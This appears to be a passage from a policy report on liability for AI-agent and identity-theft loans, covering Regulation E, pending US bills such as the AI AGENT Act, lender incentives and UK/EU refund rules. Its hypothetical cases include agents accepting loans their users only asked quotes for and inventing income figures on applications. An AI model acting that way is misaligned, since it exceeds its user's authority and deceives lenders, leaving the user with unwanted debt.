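The borrower's intent matters again if she goes bankrupt. This kind of debt survives bankruptcy only if the lender reasonably relied on a written statement about her finances that she made, or caused someone to make, with intent to deceive. A lender that accepted the $78,000 figure without checking it would struggle to show reasonable reliance, and an honest borrower could probably have the debt discharged.

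### Why Regulation E doesn't settle who owes a loan

Regulation E, the CFPB's rule on electronic payments, is probably the best-known protection against bank fraud in the United States. A consumer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days, and after that there is no limit. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

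None of this determines who owes a loan. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone makes *from* a consumer's account without authority and that brings her no benefit, and it defines an account as a checking, savings or other asset account. When a lender pays out a loan, money goes into an account, and the new debt isn't a transfer. If the thief had the money sent to his own account, no money left the nurse's account.

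The regulation could apply later, if the lender took the first $233 payment from the nurse's account without her permission. Her bank might then have to refund that payment, but the refund wouldn't cancel the other 59, and the lender could still insist that she owed them.

Regulation E could also apply if the nurse's agent borrowed the money and then sent it to someone else, but she might still bear the loss. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* makes a consumer "fully liable" when she gives someone, such as a relative or co-worker, access to her account and that person exceeds their authority, unless she has already told the bank to stop accepting their transfers. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so a court would have to decide whether the agent's provider was that person or whether the software was the nurse's tool.

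The Consumer Bankers Association warns that this exception could leave consumers paying for their agents' mistakes. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, instead warns bankers that banks may unwittingly be covering the risk of such mistakes. He gives the example of an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets with a customer's debit card, and asks whether the customer could say she was tricked into sharing the card number. Both warnings are reasonable because the rule's wording doesn't settle who bears the loss.

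Congress hasn't settled the question either. On 24 June 2026, Representative Bill Foster asked witnesses about legal certainty when "a payment goes off the rails" because an agent has done something unauthorised. *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, records the reply from the institute's Paige Pidano Paridon. She agreed that Congress and regulators should consider the issue and asked who the consumer is in such a transaction, but proposed no answer. The exchange was about payments, for which Congress passed a detailed law in 1978, and there is no equivalent set of rules for unwanted loans.

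### Who pays first

| Case | Who loses money first | Who may pay in the end | Who could have prevented it most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts an unwanted loan | The principal, through fees and interest | The agent's provider, if she can prove a claim | The provider, or a lender that asks her to confirm |
| Thief's agent borrows in a victim's name | The lender, or an investor that has bought the loan | The online platform, if its contract requires it to buy the loan back | The lender, or the bank that opened the thief's account |
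| Agent invents an income figure | Nobody until the borrower misses payments, then the lender or investor | The borrower, as far as she can pay | The provider, or a lender that checks income |

The lender has the least reason to prevent an unwanted loan, because it can usually enforce the contract and earn a fee and interest from a customer who never meant to borrow. Complaints and bad publicity may persuade it to ask the customer to confirm the loan, but a lender that skips this step could make more money in the short run.

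A lender that pays out $10,000 to someone using a stolen identity can't collect from the victim, so it has a strong reason to be careful. But the victim also suffers harm that doesn't appear in the lender's accounts. She may spend days on reports and phone calls, or lose a flat because the landlord saw the false debt. So a lender that considers only its own loss will spend too little on prevention.

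Selling the loan can weaken the lender's incentive further. Contracts for the sale of online loans commonly require the seller to buy back a loan that went to an identity thief, while the investor bears ordinary defaults. A platform with such a contract has good reason to pay for a liveness check but less reason to pay for a tool that catches borrowers who stack loans under their own names, since the investor takes those losses. It also saves money when it classifies a doubtful case as an ordinary default instead of fraud. Investors can respond by refusing to buy from a platform with poor results, so the problem is milder than it was with government-guaranteed pandemic loans.

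### Making lenders pay for weak checks

Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor, argued in *Internalizing Identity Theft* (2009) that lenders tolerate identity theft because other people bear much of the loss. He examined a small number of fraudulent applications and found that lenders had approved some with obvious errors. If lenders had to compensate victims, they would have more reason to check applications for such errors.

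Courts have disagreed over whether identity-theft victims can sue banks that issue cards to impostors. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), South Carolina's highest court rejected such a claim because the victim wasn't the banks' customer. A federal court in Tennessee let a similar claim proceed in *Wolfe v. MBNA* (2007). Federal rules already require lenders to have a programme for spotting signs of identity theft, but regulators, not victims, enforce them. The consumer-protection measures in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, include no current bill that would make lenders compensate victims for weak identity checks.

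The main objection is that lenders would turn away more honest people. Under the costs assumed earlier, a lender does best to refuse anyone whose chance of being a fraudster is above 4.8%. If it also had to pay each victim $2,000, that threshold would fall to 3.4%. The lender would then also refuse applicants between the two thresholds, many of whom would probably have little credit history. A narrower rule could make lenders pay only when they had ignored an obvious warning, such as a birth date that didn't match the bureau's file, but victims would then have to prove what the lender had seen.

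### Duties on the companies that provide agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would go furthest in regulating agent providers. He introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that it was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. Steptoe's August tracker still listed it as introduced, along with the other AI liability and fraud bills discussed below. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

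The draft AI AGENT Act would let people use registered agents on large online platforms. Providers would register with the FTC, and their agents would have to follow users' instructions, avoid conflicts of interest and keep records of their actions. A summary of the June draft includes online personal finance among the intended uses (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The FTC would write the detailed rules with the CFPB and the FDIC, according to DLA Piper (2026).

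Some of these duties would have helped the nurse, since an agent that accepted a loan when she had asked for quotes would have broken its duty to follow her directions. The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) would also require the FTC to set up a way to verify that a request came on a user's behalf, and a way to tell platforms promptly when a user withdraws permission.

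But the bill doesn't decide whether she owes the loan. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that it doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide the losses when an agent acts without authorisation. It also doesn't address agents that operate a user's own browser, which is how an agent would fill in a lender's public form. The bill would identify the companies that provide agents, but registering a provider doesn't check who its users are.

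The record-keeping duty also has a gap. According to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), an agent must record its actions in real time and give the records to the user, unless the user has told it to delete them. This exception protects privacy, but a fraudster could use it to erase evidence. A provider could instead keep a sealed log for a fixed time and release it only to the user or under a court order. That wouldn't work when someone runs an open model on a home computer, because there would be no provider to keep the log.

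States could also impose such duties through licensing. One participant at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium suggested that states license AI providers as they do money transmitters. They could then require a surety bond to fund compensation if an agent caused losses. Others objected that licensing would shut out small companies, since getting money transmitter licences in 49 states can take two years and cost more than $1 million.

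The association favours private rules for now. Card networks already promise that customers won't have to pay for unauthorised transactions, which is more than the law requires. This is harder to do for personal loans, because lenders don't all belong to a network that could expel them for breaking its rules. A bank that lends through several platforms could still impose similar terms on each of them by contract.

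### Verification companies and safe harbours

A lender usually pays when its identity-verification supplier misses a fake, though it can try to recover its losses under the contract.

The proposal that comes closest to direct liability is the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley. According to Steptoe's summary, the bill would create a federal right to sue the developers and deployers of AI systems that harm consumers or businesses. It isn't specifically about identity checks, but it might cover both a company whose AI accepted a forged licence and the bank that used the product, so a victim could have a claim against both.

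Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applicants send fake licences, and that every fake the software passes costs the lender $10,000. The best product in the government's document tests accepted 0.88% of fakes, so the lender would lose about 88 cents per applicant. With a product that accepted 13.8%, it would lose about $13.80. If verification companies had to cover those losses, the company selling the weaker product would have to improve it or charge far more. Lenders could then learn something about quality from the price, which would help because the government didn't name the products it tested.

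A verification company that has to pay for the fakes it misses can cut its losses by rejecting more people. Any contract or law that imposed this liability would therefore also need a penalty for wrongly rejecting honest applicants.

A safe harbour instead protects a company that has used an approved method. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (S. 2081) would give some AI developers immunity from civil lawsuits if they met set conditions. Because it covers developers, it would do little for a lender deciding which identity check to use. The bank regulators' September 2026 answers on mobile driver's licences aren't a safe harbour either.

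Under the AI AGENT Act, an agent provider certified by a recognised body would be presumed to have complied unless an opponent produced evidence that it hadn't. This protection is weaker than full immunity, which seems better because an approved method can become obsolete. A law written fifteen years ago might well have approved knowledge questions, and lenders would then have had little reason to replace them once thieves could buy the answers. Instead of approving a particular method, a safe harbour could depend on recent test results, such as accepting fewer than 1% of fakes while rejecting fewer than 5% of genuine documents.

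### Tougher penalties for using AI

Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act (H.R. 6306) in November 2025. Dunn argued that the law had to keep up with the technology (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials*, 2025). The bill would set a maximum penalty of a $2 million fine and 30 years in prison for AI-assisted bank fraud (U.S. Congress, *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, 2025).

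The existing maximum is a $1 million fine and 30 years in prison, so only the fine would rise. A higher fine is unlikely to deter the man who borrowed $90,000 and disappeared, because he could never pay even the current one. The bill also keeps the word "knowingly", so it wouldn't change anything for a borrower whose agent invented an income without telling her. To get the higher fine, a prosecutor would have to prove that the fraudster used AI, which lenders often can't detect, even though the loss is no larger than if he had typed the form himself.

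The AI Fraud Accountability Act (H.R. 7786 and S. 3982), from Representative Vern Buchanan and Senator Tim Sheehy, is closer to the problem of synthetic identities. It would ban using AI or other technology to impersonate a real or imaginary person with intent to defraud. Existing fraud laws already cover most invented borrowers, so the bill's plans for cooperation with foreign police may be more useful than the ban itself. A new US offence does little to deter fraudsters abroad if nobody can arrest them.

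A planning bill, H.R. 2152, has advanced further. The House Financial Services Committee approved it on 13 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud* (2026). The bill would direct federal agencies to write a strategy on AI-powered fraud in financial institutions, but it wouldn't change who pays for a fraudulent loan.

### What payment rules in the UK and EU could add

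The UK has moved many fraud losses from customers to payment firms. Since October 2024, firms have had to refund most consumers tricked into sending a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that makes payment firms refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank.

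These rules cover payments, not loans. If a fraudster persuaded a British customer to borrow £10,000 and transfer it to him, she would still owe the lender, though she might get the transfer refunded and could use that money to repay the loan.

The UK's split could be useful for loans because it charges half the loss to the firm that received the money. When a thief has a $10,000 loan paid into an account opened under a false name, the US lender normally bears the whole loss, while the bank that opened the account may lose nothing. Charging that bank $5,000 would give it a reason to check new customers more carefully, which could leave thieves with fewer accounts to use.

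Banks might respond by refusing accounts to people who merely look risky, and those people already have few rights to an explanation. There is also less reason to protect a lender than a deceived consumer, because the lender chose to make the loan and could have checked the applicant. If it could always recover half its loss, it might check less. It would be better to make the receiving bank pay only when it had skipped a reasonable check and the lender hadn't.
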